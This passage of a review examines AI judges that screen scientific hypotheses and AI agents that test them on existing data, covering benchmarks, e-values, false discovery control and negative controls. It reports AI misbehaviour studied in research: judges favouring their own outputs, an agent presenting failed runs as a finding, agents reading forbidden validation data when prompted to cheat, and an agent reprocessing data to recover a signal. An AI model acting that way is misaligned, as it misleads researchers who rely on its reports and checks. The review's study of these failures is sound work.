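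Most of the models accepted all 11 supported hypotheses, but they rejected only one to three of the six unsupported ones. With only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rejection rate runs from under 1% to 64% for one rejection, and from 12% to 88% for three. The study is therefore too small to show which model is the best judge. Overall accuracy can also be misleading, since a judge that accepted every hypothesis would have been right on 11 of the 17, and the models were right on between 9 and 14.

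GPT-4o also missed 46% of the good proposals (a recall of 0.54). If 10% of all proposals were good, then even with a specificity of 0.50, only 10.7% of those accepted by a judge with that recall would be good, which is hardly better than picking at random.

The prompt probably made the models more likely to accept hypotheses. It told each one to imagine being a medical researcher trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis before asking whether such evidence existed. A neutral question, or one that also asked for evidence against the hypothesis, might have produced more rejections.

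The models' references were less reliable than their verdicts. Ahmed and colleagues checked 369 papers cited by the eight models and found that 103 existed and 67 supported the hypothesis. Gemini Pro did best, with 28 real papers out of 48, while none of Mistral's 46 were real. Llama 4 Maverick gave the most correct verdicts, 14 out of 17, but only one of its 42 references was a real paper that supported the claim. A correct verdict therefore doesn't show that the references are sound, so someone has to check each one. These are older models, and those that reported looking up documents generally did better, so invented references are probably less common now.

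### Asking models whether the test is sound

A judge might do better with the easier question of whether the planned experiment could test the hypothesis. Answering it depends mostly on what the proposal says, while judging whether the hypothesis is true may require facts that nobody has yet. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the easier question to 12 models in *SoundnessBench*.

The proposals were drawn from 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2026. Papers stayed in the set if their reviewers agreed closely about soundness and their soundness scores were not middling. Each remaining paper was cut back to a proposal containing the hypothesis and the planned experiments but no results. This left 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones, whose flaws include weak comparison methods, leaked data and measures that don't match the claim.

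With a standard prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals on average. A harsher prompt included an instruction to assume low soundness unless the idea and design were clearly strong. The final column shows how much approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound.

| Judge and prompt | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
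| Average of 12 models, standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 1.2 |
| Average of 12 models, harsh | 36.2% | 19.9% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 35.4% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4, harsh | 0.0% | 0.0% | undefined |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 71.8% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, harsh | 66.4% | 27.8% | 2.4 |

The harsher prompt mostly replaced false positives with false negatives. On average, an approved proposal was somewhat more likely to be sound than before, but the models rejected nearly two thirds of the sound proposals. GPT-5.4 was the best of the 12 judges under the standard prompt and useless under the harsher one, because it rejected everything, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved. Nobody could have predicted this from the wording of the prompt, so a team that wants a stricter judge has to test its new prompt on the model it uses.

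The conference reviewers had seen each paper's results, which may have influenced how they judged its design. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Searching the literature didn't solve the problem either. At its most balanced setting, a tool that looks up related papers before scoring approved 73.3% of sound proposals and 65.7% of unsound ones, so its approval was only weak evidence that a proposal was sound.

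Another experiment helps explain the failures. When the researchers altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%. The model takes the method into account and can detect a blatant mismatch, but it misses many of the subtler flaws in real proposals. The benchmark covers only machine learning, and a sound proposal can still have a false hypothesis.

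### Judges that answer "uncertain"

*Propose, Critique, Falsify*, an ICML 2026 benchmark, tested pipelines in which one agent proposes a claim and others criticise it and try to show that it is false. It used five models on biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments and judgements of novelty. The pipelines sharply increased the number of true claims that the models failed to accept, instead of lowering the false discovery rate as intended.

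Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious, often answering "uncertain" when a definite answer might have been wrong. In many conditions, the false discovery rate was undefined because the judge accepted no claims. GPT-5.4 instead labelled nearly all claims valid, with a false discovery rate of 0.75. The same model rejected every proposal under Ho and colleagues' harsh prompt. Every model tested had a higher false discovery rate after refining its own work over several rounds.

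A judge that may abstain can look better than it is. If it accepts 10 of 100 true hypotheses and 10 of 900 false ones, and answers "uncertain" to the rest, half of the accepted hypotheses are true, compared with 10% of all the hypotheses. But the other 90 true hypotheses are marked "uncertain", and the laboratory loses them if it treats that answer as a rejection.

Teams also need to define "uncertain". *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) reserves it for claims on which relevant evidence exists but doesn't settle the matter. The paper uses "refute" to mean only that there are no good grounds for accepting a claim, so the label covers claims with no substantial evidence behind them as well as claims that the evidence contradicts. This rule makes sense for checking what a field already agrees on, but it would label nearly all new hypotheses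 "refute" because nobody has studied them yet.

### Scoring support in the literature

Another approach is to check the reasoning behind a hypothesis against published work. Xiong, Xie and colleagues built a benchmark called TruthHypo to test whether this helps (*Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, 2025). It uses a large database of relations that papers report between genes, chemicals and diseases. The models could use relations published before 2023 and had to predict ones that first appeared in papers from 2024 onwards, such as whether a certain chemical raises or lowers the activity of a certain gene. The 2,024 questions also included pairs with no known relation.

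GPT-4o with access to both the older papers and the older part of the database performed best, choosing the right answer 67% of the time. The models were better at predicting that two things were related than at predicting how.

The groundedness score is the share of claims in the model's explanation that older papers and database entries fully support. A language model splits the explanation into single claims, a search finds papers and entries relevant to each claim, and a model checks whether they fully support it. GPT-4o-mini's answers about chemicals and genes were 61% accurate overall and 73% accurate when the groundedness score was above 80%.

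The score was less useful for choosing among answers to the same question. When GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers and Xiong and colleagues kept the one with the highest score, accuracy rose from 59.9% to 63.4%, compared with 60.5% for the most common answer. When the model had no access to outside sources, the most common answer was more accurate than the highest-scoring one, at 61.9% against 59.8%.

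They also tried the score on free-form hypotheses, using 54 pairs in which one hypothesis scored much higher than the other. Two experts picked the higher-scoring one as more likely to be true 59% of the time. The paper reports this as statistically significant, but it is weak evidence. 59% is 32 of the 54 pairs, and 54 coin flips produce 32 or more heads about 11% of the time.

A hypothesis's groundedness score can differ from its truth for several reasons. TruthHypo labels a relation "true" if more than one later paper reported it, but papers can share an error. "No relation" means only that the database doesn't contain one, and researchers may still find it. The score also applies mainly to the premises. A drug hypothesis built from two known links in a knowledge graph has support for two of its three claims before anyone has tested the third, which is the one that matters. A familiar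 hypothesis with a weak argument can easily score higher than a correct one that departs from earlier work.

A judge that looks for published support will also find many papers reporting effects and few reporting none. Evans, Honglin Bao and four colleagues analysed about 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that, on average, 74% of those in medicine and 77% of those in social science had no null claim in the abstract. The share had been falling but rose after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, though the timing doesn't prove that language models caused the rise.

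### What scientists look for in AI proposals

The same study is the largest comparison so far between AI judges and working scientists. Evans and colleagues invited scientists who had written 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate ideas based on their own papers. A model extracted the scientific puzzle and its background from each paper, and a filter removed passages that revealed the scientists' own hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses from the remaining text. Each scientist received five that differed as much as possible and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt them. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, or about one scientist for every 18 preprints. Respondents were similar to nonrespondents on every characteristic the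 researchers could observe.

Three AI judges then scored the hypotheses with the same instructions. The best was a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web. No judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in those ratings. The judges gave nearly everything a score slightly above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores barely changed this. They came closest to the scientists when rating how likely a hypothesis was to be true, which is the most relevant measure for screening.

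Scientists also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge could do. Evans and colleagues found that two reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings, and its biology version picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated more probable in 67% of pairs. The best existing model reached 55%. So a modest amount of training on expert ratings can produce a judge that predicts expert opinion about as well as another expert would, though the comparison is rough because reviewing a finished paper differs from rating a one-sentence idea.

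Predicting expert opinion is useful only if the experts are right. Scientists cared most about whether a hypothesis was probable. Their willingness to adopt it rose by 0.31 points for each additional point of rated probability, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists in biology and medicine gave probability the most weight, perhaps because failed experiments cost them more.

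They also preferred ideas that resembled their own. This is partly reasonable, because they had already tested their own hypotheses and so had grounds for thinking a similar one was true. But the preference remained among ideas with the same ratings for probability, feasibility and novelty. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas, though they rated the quality of those ideas no lower. The results of a screen therefore depend on who is on the panel.

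A screen can select only from the hypotheses that have been proposed. People rarely propose null hypotheses (claims of no effect), and every model did so even less often, according to the paper's detailed results, which are a little less absolute than its summary. The people who run a screen therefore have to add null hypotheses themselves.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

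Expert ratings of untested ideas would be a good standard if they predicted how the ideas turned out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether they do. In an earlier study, experts had rated research ideas about language models without knowing which were written by people and which by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They scored the AI ideas higher.

For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, 19 of them a human idea and 24 an AI idea, assigned at random within the topics they had chosen. They spent 103 hours on average and could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the results. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

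| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Once reviewers could see the results, scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' predicted effectiveness fell by almost two points, while that of the human ideas barely changed. Human ideas then scored higher on every measure, but the differences weren't statistically significant when each idea's scores were averaged into one. The study is much stronger evidence that experts had overrated the AI ideas than that human ideas are better.

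The people who carried out AI ideas spent about 94 hours on them, compared with 113 for human ideas. That could have hurt the results, although reviewers rated both groups equally on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Six of the AI ideas included evaluations by human volunteers, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save money. One of these planned evaluations had been a major reason for its idea's high excitement score. Leaving out all six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

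Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to seem less so afterwards. The reviewers' comments suggest this happened because they had often assumed beforehand that the method would work and asked how exciting that would be. After the experiments, they asked whether it had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and poorly chosen measures that almost nobody had mentioned before.

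The ideas were all about ways of prompting language models, and a model from 2024 wrote them. A newer model may write proposals that hold up better. The finding about the experts is less likely to become outdated, because they judged polished text without results, as any reviewer of untested ideas must. It also affects how to interpret the low correlations in Evans and colleagues' study. When an AI judge disagrees with experts about untested ideas, either may be wrong, and only testing the ideas can show which.

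### Models that judge their own proposals

In many AI scientist systems, the same model writes and ranks the hypotheses, so it may favour its own work. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that earlier studies found signs of this preference, often stronger in larger and more capable models.

Models can also misread their own mistakes. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its daily work. According to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

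*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error from an earlier round of the same project. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If the same model had then screened hypotheses based on the pilot, it would have started from its own spurious finding.

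An AI judge may prefer its own answer because it is biased or because the answer is better. Chen and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly used subjective tasks, where either preference is defensible, so they used tasks with checkable answers to separate the two explanations. Judges also vote erratically on questions that are too hard for them, which can look like favouritism. Untested hypotheses have no known answer to check against, but a team can still see whether a model ranks its own proposals higher than other judges do, and ignore its vote on those proposals if it does.

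### Setting up a screen

Having a different model judge the proposals removes the direct conflict, but two models trained on much the same text may share mistaken beliefs. Evans and colleagues found no sign that models from the same company produced ideas more alike than models from different companies, so choosing a judge from another company may add little independence.

The gain from a second judge depends on that independence. Suppose 10% of proposed hypotheses are true, and each judge accepts every true hypothesis and half of the false ones. With one judge, 18% of the accepted hypotheses are true. Requiring a second judge's vote raises that share to 31% if the judges' errors are independent, because only a quarter of the false hypotheses pass, but leaves it at 18% if they make the same errors. A judge that works differently, such as a human specialist or a program that checks units and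 sample sizes, is likely to add more than a third language model.

Hiding who wrote each proposal from the judges is easy and useful. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 compared news summaries labelled to show who wrote them. When the experimenters swapped the labels, the models' preference for their own summaries reversed on one dataset. Removing labels would prevent that error, but a model may still recognise its own style. Having a third model rewrite all the proposals in the same plain format makes this harder. It would also stop human reviewers from rewarding an idea for being well written.

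Teams should test a screen on hypotheses with known outcomes before relying on it. The test set needs plenty of false hypotheses, because a judge that accepts every hypothesis gets all the true ones right. If the judge rejects 50 out of 100 false hypotheses, its specificity is between about 40% and 60%. Rejecting three out of six would give a much wider range. The outcomes should be more recent than an AI judge's training data, so that it can't have already seen them.

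A laboratory's own failed experiments are the best source of false hypotheses because they are realistic and many were never published. Planting errors in good proposals is easier but makes the judge look more accurate than it is. In Ho and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 caught 99% of the planted mismatches, but with the same kind of prompt it approved more than a third of the proposals that were really unsound. The team has to repeat the calibration whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

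Allowing an "uncertain" verdict is worthwhile because the judge would otherwise have to guess in cases it can't decide. The team should decide in advance how to handle hypotheses marked uncertain, for example by having a specialist read them. It should also report the shares of calibration cases that the judge accepted, rejected and left undecided, separately for true and false cases. A false discovery rate alone can't distinguish a careful judge from one that rarely gives a definite verdict.

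Human reviewers also need some structure. Si and colleagues' results suggest asking them what the experiment would have to be compared with, what it would cost and how it could mislead, before asking whether the idea is exciting. Each reviewer can also write down a probability that the hypothesis will pass its test. The team can later compare these probabilities with the results to learn whose estimates to take seriously.

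### Whether strict screens discard original ideas

Critics of strict screening argue that it removes the hypotheses a field would learn most from. An original idea has little published support, so it gets a low groundedness score. Experts give novelty less than half the weight they give probability and prefer ideas like their own, and a judge trained on their ratings picks up the same preferences. A hypothesis with a 2% chance of being true can be worth testing before one with a 20% chance if confirming it would be more than ten times as valuable.

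Apparent originality is also a poor guide. In the execution study, the AI ideas led by almost a full point on novelty before they were carried out and trailed slightly afterward. Some proposals that a screen rejects as too original would have looked ordinary, or wrong, after a few weeks of work. Skipping the screen doesn't protect original ideas either. When there are more proposals than tests, most will go untested anyway, and each test of a false hypothesis displaces a test of another that might have been both original and true.

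The objection is strongest against screens that score how plausible a hypothesis sounds or how much literature supports it. It is much weaker against a screen for soundness, because whether an experiment could refute a claim doesn't depend on how surprising the claim is. A strange idea with a good test should pass. In practice, a judge may still confuse strangeness with unsoundness, and the harsh prompt in Ho and colleagues' study shows how many good proposals a strict judge can reject.

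A team can therefore exclude unsound hypotheses and score the rest separately for probability and importance. It can also test a random sample of the rejected hypotheses. This gives original ideas that every judge disliked some chance of being tested, and it can show whether the screen helps, though that takes a fair number of tests.

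## Testing hypotheses on existing data

Once a hypothesis has passed screening, the cheapest way to test it empirically is usually to analyze existing data, such as a health survey or a gene database. An AI agent can write and run the analysis in minutes. It can also run hundreds of analyses, which makes it easy to produce spurious findings, meaning results that look real but come from chance, bias, leaked information or a faulty analysis.

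### How a search produces spurious findings

Kosmos, an AI scientist agent (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), explores a dataset for up to 12 hours and launches an average of 166 data-analysis tasks per run. If each task tested one false hypothesis at the 5% level, about eight would pass by chance. A report that presented only those eight would make the run look productive, even though every result was a false positive.

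A single hypothesis allows many analyses, because the analyst has to decide which records to drop, how to measure each variable and what to adjust for. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents independently tested the same six hypotheses about market quality on ten years of trading data for one fund. They disagreed much as human research teams had in an earlier study. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises similar work by Bertran and colleagues, in which the choice of model and the persona it was told to adopt changed the conclusions even among methodologically sound runs. An AI reviewer approved 86% of the reports. Checking that an analysis is sound therefore doesn't prevent someone from running 20 sound analyses and reporting the one they like. If a language model labels the texts in the dataset, the choice of model and prompt can also lead to a false result, as *Large Language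 Model Hacking* (2025) describes.

An AI's verdict on a hypothesis can also change when its estimates barely do. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told two coding agents to choose, among defensible approaches, the one whose result was closest to the hypothesis. The share of estimates that were significant in the predicted direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and both increases were small enough to be due to chance. The first agent still reversed its verdict, because it became more lenient about what counted as support. In one run, it relied on a p-value of 0.10.

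A hypothesis will almost always pass a test on the same data that suggested it. The strongest of 1,000 chance associations typically has a p-value of around 0.001, but on new data it has only a 5% chance of meeting the usual 0.05 threshold.

### The order of work

The standard protection is to do things in a fixed order.

1. Split the data before the agent sees any of it.
2. Let the agent explore one part, then fix the hypothesis, the test and the rule for deciding whether it passed.
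3. Run that test once on the held-out data, the part that the agent has not seen.
4. Correct the significance level for every hypothesis tried, including the abandoned ones.
5. Repeat the whole procedure on data known to hold no effect, as a negative control.

*CONFIRM* (2026), a system for checking claims about brain scans, follows this pattern. Each claim has a frozen analysis plan that a computer can run, and separate datasets for discovery, replication and a final holdout. No participant appears in more than one dataset.

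In one case study in *OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026), an agent analysed thousands of single brain cells from only eight donors. Cells from the same person resemble each other. If the cells were split at random into one set for finding hypotheses and another for testing them, every donor would be in both sets, and a quirk of one donor would appear to replicate. The data have to be split by donor instead, but with only eight donors, that would leave very little data in either set.

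The agent must run the test on the held-out data only once, because if the test fails and the agent adjusts the analysis and tries again, those data become part of the exploration.

Splitting the data reduces statistical power. A study that would have had 80% power with its full sample has only about 51% with half of it. Someone with a small dataset may do better to explore all of it and test the result on a different dataset.

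The Bonferroni method corrects for the number of hypotheses by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.03, and five above 0.2. Without correction, five hypotheses pass at the 0.05 level. Bonferroni lowers the threshold to 0.005, and two pass. It limits the chance of even one false positive, which is stricter than most exploratory work needs.

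The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, and so on, up to 0.05 for the tenth. The largest p-value that meets its threshold passes, along with all smaller ones. Here that is 0.019, which is below its threshold of 0.020, so four hypotheses pass.

### POPPER: combining several tests of one hypothesis

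Many hypotheses are too broad for one test. For example, "Gene A regulates the production of protein B" has consequences in several kinds of data, but no single consequence is decisive. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin et al., 2025) describes POPPER, a system that tests such consequences one after another and combines the results.

In POPPER, one agent derives a measurable implication of the hypothesis and designs a test that could fail to find it. The agent is given the names and descriptions of the available data tables but not their values. A separate model then checks whether the proposed test is relevant. If it is, a second agent writes and runs the code and returns a p-value. POPPER converts the p-value to an e-value, multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests, and stops if the product reaches 1 divided by the significance level.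 Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed maximum number of tests.

An e-value is a measure of evidence against "no effect" whose average is at most 1 when there is no effect. POPPER calculates it as

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.5, this becomes 0.5/√p. When there is no effect, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The average of 0.5/√p over that range is 1, so the formula meets the definition.

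Multiplying the results is like starting with £1 and betting the whole pot on each test in turn. If the hypothesis is false, each bet breaks even on average at best, so the chance that the pot ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however many tests the person runs and whenever they choose to stop. With ordinary p-values, checking after every test and stopping at the first good result raises the error rate.

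Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 3.5 | 17.7 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 28.0 |

The product of the e-values passes 20, the threshold for a 5% significance level, after the third test. At a 10% level the threshold is 10, and POPPER would have stopped after the second test. The conversion from p-values to e-values is conservative, since a single test needs a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20. Any p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1, which lowers the product.

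In the paper's example, four tests examined whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the immune protein interleukin-2. Three gave p-values of 1.0, 0.0088 and 0.00047, and the fourth produced no result. The three corresponding e-values are 0.5, 5.3 and 23.1, which multiply to about 61. The paper gives 30.8, which the formula yields if the test without a result counts as a p-value of 1, but the hypothesis passes with either product.

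### When POPPER's guarantee holds

The 1-in-20 limit depends on three conditions. If the main hypothesis is false, the effect that each test looks for must also be absent. Each e-value must be valid given everything the agents already know, so they can't choose a test because they already know its result. The decision to stop testing may depend only on results already obtained.

The ZAP70 example shows how hard the first condition is to meet. One test checked whether the gene's activity correlates with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues. Two genes can both be active in immune tissue without either regulating the other, so the correlation could exist even if the hypothesis is false. Huang and colleagues compared the relevance checker with human raters on 90 proposed tests. The checker classified 85% as strongly implied by the hypothesis, and the raters classified 77% that way.

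Leakage violates the second condition. A language model that has read papers about a public dataset may know which comparisons are statistically significant, even if it can't access the data itself. Huang and colleagues recommend using datasets that are unlikely to be in the training text, which rules out many of the best-known ones.

The hypotheses came from DiscoveryBench, which has 86 from six fields, and from two other sets about genes that regulate immune proteins. Error rates were measured by shuffling the columns of each dataset, which removes any real association. All tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a 10% significance level.

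| Result | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| False hypotheses that passed | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| True hypotheses that passed (power) | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| False hypotheses that passed, without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| False hypotheses that passed, with a classical way of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

POPPER stayed close to its 10% target, and the last two rows show that both the relevance checker and the e-values are needed. The model also matters, since 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses passed with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians who tested the same hypotheses had error rates and power similar to POPPER's, though the sample was small, and POPPER was almost ten times faster.

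Shuffling removes confounding along with everything else, so these error rates reflect only chance and careless testing. In practice, false hypotheses often come with real correlations, and POPPER may pass more of those. Among 128 failures that Huang and colleagues examined, the most common cause was a misread p-value (36%), followed by an ineffective test (28%) and a test that the hypothesis didn't imply (17%). Only one was an outright invention.

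POPPER also controls errors for only one hypothesis at a time. If 10% of the hypotheses tested are true, its 10% false-positive rate and roughly 60% power mean that only about 40% of the hypotheses that pass are true. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to methods that work across hypotheses.

### An error budget for a stream of hypotheses

Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values at once, but an agent proposes its next hypothesis after seeing the last result. LORD, short for "levels based on recent discovery", handles a stream by treating the significance level as a budget. Each test spends some of it and each discovery earns some back. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, gives the threshold for test number t as

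α_t = γ_t × W₀ + (α − W₀) × (the sum of γ_(t − τ) over all earlier discoveries, where τ is the number of the test that made the discovery).

Here α is the target false discovery rate, W₀ is the starting budget, and the γ values are a fixed series of shrinking fractions that add up to 1. The first term allocates a smaller share of the starting budget to each successive test. The second term adds a reward for each earlier discovery, and that reward is largest just after the discovery.

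Sargsyan illustrates this with five ideas for improving a program that classifies wines. The example uses invented p-values, a target of 5% and a starting budget of 0.005.

| Test | Idea | p-value | LORD threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different kernel | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | Rescaled inputs | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | Tuned regularisation | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
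| 4 | Polynomial kernel | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | Fewer inputs | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

The first fraction is about 0.0535, so the first threshold is 0.005 × 0.0535, or 0.00027. After the first discovery, the next threshold is about nine times higher. The second idea would have passed an ordinary 5% test but fails here.

Sargsyan then simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were true. Testing each at the 5% level found 64% of the true effects (about 128), but 41% of the roughly 218 reported discoveries were false. With LORD, only 1.1% of discoveries were false, but power fell to 29%, or about 58 true effects. A laboratory that can easily retest everything might prefer the longer list, but one about to commit years of work should want the shorter one. Researchers are also applying false discovery control to the behaviour of AI models, as in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False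 Discovery Rate Control* (2026).

An agent left to apply the correction itself may fail to do so. In Sargsyan's architecture, the program that runs the tests can't return a result without updating the budget. A separate program, which the language model can't edit, chooses the statistical test and loads the held-out data. Each hypothesis gets its own portion of those data, because a hypothesis proposed after the model saw earlier results could otherwise depend on the data used to test it.

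### Why leakage defeats any correction

All these corrections assume that a false hypothesis is equally likely to produce any p-value. A model trained on the data later used to test it can score well by memorising them. The p-value might then be 0.00001, which passes every threshold in the table above, although the model has not really improved. Under LORD, the false discovery also adds to the budget, which loosens the thresholds for the next hypotheses.

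Sargsyan tested whether a language model would read validation data that it wasn't supposed to use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 programs for each combination of two datasets and two prompts, and every prompt gave the location of the validation file. With ordinary instructions, no program tried to open the file. When the prompt rewarded only accuracy and told the model to load any test data it could find, every working program read it. No program could read the file inside a sandbox from which it had been removed.

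The hostile prompt explicitly told agents to cheat, so the experiment shows that the barrier works but provides little evidence of how often agents cheat unprompted. The sandbox was a separate component that the main system did not yet use. It also can't hide a public dataset, because a program can load the data from a software library or a model may have memorised it.

### Code that runs and tests that are wrong

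A p-value can be invalid without any leakage. Sargsyan's system originally compared models with a paired t-test across overlapping portions of the same data, which treats reused examples as independent evidence. In simulations with no real difference, that test gave a false positive 37% of the time instead of 5%. On real wine data, it gave three of the five ideas p-values below 0.0001, and LORD accepted all three. A valid test gave the same three ideas p-values of 0.125 or more. At least one of them, rescaling the inputs, does help, but the held-out samples were too small to show it.

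*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make this kind of mistake. Its benchmark, P-Bench, has 425 tasks from published economics and biology papers and from biostatistics teaching materials. Each task gives the agent a question and a dataset, and the agent has to choose a test, run it and report a p-value and a verdict. In one example, a few extreme tumours created an apparent link between the number of mutations and sample purity. GPT-5.4 noticed the outliers but still ran a linear regression and reported a significant association, whereas a rank-based test found none.

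The strict score in the table requires the right verdict and a p-value close to the reference analysis.

| Model | Easy tasks, right verdict | Easy tasks, strict | Hard tasks, right verdict | Hard tasks, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before training | 61.4% | 36.3% | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| Fisher-R1-7B, after training | 87.0% | 65.7% | 63.4% | 30.6% |
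| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

A verdict has only two possible values, so 58.3% on the hard tasks is not far above chance. The strict score probably understates performance, because the benchmark accepts only p-values close to the published one, even though more than one test can be defensible.

Miao and colleagues trained Fisher-R1 from a small open model, first on worked analyses and then with rewards given mainly for p-values close to the correct ones on simulated datasets. In one run through all 425 tasks, the 7B model failed to complete 36 analyses, down from 185, and chose a wrong method in 29, down from 50. Wrong methods fell from about 21% to 7% of completed analyses. Most of the gain therefore came from completing more analyses, but better choice of method also contributed.

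Training helped less on tasks where the researchers had added data problems such as extreme values, raising the strict score from 12% to 23%. P-Bench tests one hypothesis at a time at a fixed 5% significance level, so a good score doesn't show whether an agent corrects for the other hypotheses it has tried.

### Negative controls

A negative control can catch errors that nobody thought to look for. The simplest kind shuffles the labels, for example by randomly reassigning which patients count as ill. Any effect the pipeline then reports is spurious.

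The control has to go through the whole procedure, including the steps that choose which result to report, as *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues. Suppose that when a hypothesis is true, a system picks the predicted option from among 100 in 90% of runs. If it would pick that option in only 1% of runs when the hypothesis is false, a match multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by 90. But if the full procedure produces the predicted option in 30% of runs on shuffled data, a match multiplies those odds by only 3.

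*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's verdicts. The agent rates its answer from 0 for a strong no to 100 for a strong yes, on the real data and on many versions with every column shuffled. If it often answers 80 on the shuffled versions too, an 80 on the real data is very little evidence for a yes. Other runs use the unshuffled data but add a sentence to the prompt expressing a firm belief that the answer is "no", to test whether the agent follows the data or the user.

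Roberts and colleagues used a negative control to test their own agent, OpenScientist. The agent had used gene activity in 99 samples to propose hypotheses about how multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, develops from its precursor stages. They then gave it four hypotheses to test on 162 samples from another group of patients, and on a copy of those data with the disease stages shuffled. They didn't tell the agent about the shuffling.

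The agent found support for three hypotheses in the real data. One was that gene activity differs widely between stages, and the agent counted 6,653 differences. In the shuffled data, it found no significant change in the genes behind another of the hypotheses, but it still reported 582 differences between stages, which shuffling had made meaningless. The paper's results section presents the shuffled-data results as a successful rejection. Its discussion is more cautious, stating that some hypotheses remained supported after randomisation and that the system doesn't correct for multiple tests across its rounds of analysis.

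A single shuffle can't show why 582 genes appeared to differ. Genes act in groups, so if the shuffled labels happen to line up with one large group, hundreds of genes can appear to differ at once. A faulty test could also produce this result. Repeating the shuffle a hundred times would distinguish a rare accident from a pipeline that routinely finds hundreds of false differences.

The control also casts doubt on the agent's rejection of the hypothesis that the critical change occurs between the two precursor stages. The agent found more differences in the step before, from healthy cells to the first precursor. Roberts and colleagues call this finding a genuine biological insight, partly because both datasets showed it. But the stages in the shuffled dataset are random, so the same ranking there can't come from biology. It may simply come from the number of samples in each group.

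OpenScientist noticed that something was wrong with the shuffled data, reporting a signal almost seven times weaker than in the real data. But it suggested processing the data differently "to recover biological signal". If an agent treats the absence of an effect as a processing problem and keeps trying to fix it, it will eventually find an effect.

### What the logs showed and the papers did not

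Readers can't tell from a finished paper alone how many analyses were behind it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. It used an invented task about patterns of coloured shapes, so that neither system could have learned the answers in training.

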